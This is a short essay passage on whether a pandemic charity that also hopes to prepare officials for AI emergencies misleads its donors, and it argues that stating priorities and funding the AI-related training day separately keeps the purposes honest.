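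The usual reply to the charge of dishonesty is that most projects have several purposes and can state them. A school teaches children and also looks after them while their parents work, and nobody feels deceived. The pandemic charity could say that it trains officials for outbreaks and also hopes to prepare them for AI emergencies. This answers the charge as long as the charity also explains which purpose takes priority when they conflict. A donor who hears only "We also help with AI" can't know whether the charity would accept more deaths from disease to help more with AI.

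Separate funding can keep the purposes apart better than a mission statement can. The charity could run four days of outbreak training with its health donors' money and ask a funder interested in AI to pay for a fifth. The health donors would get everything they paid for, and the ministry could decline the extra day. If no AI funder thought that day was worth its cost, that would be some evidence against the charity's claim to help with AI.
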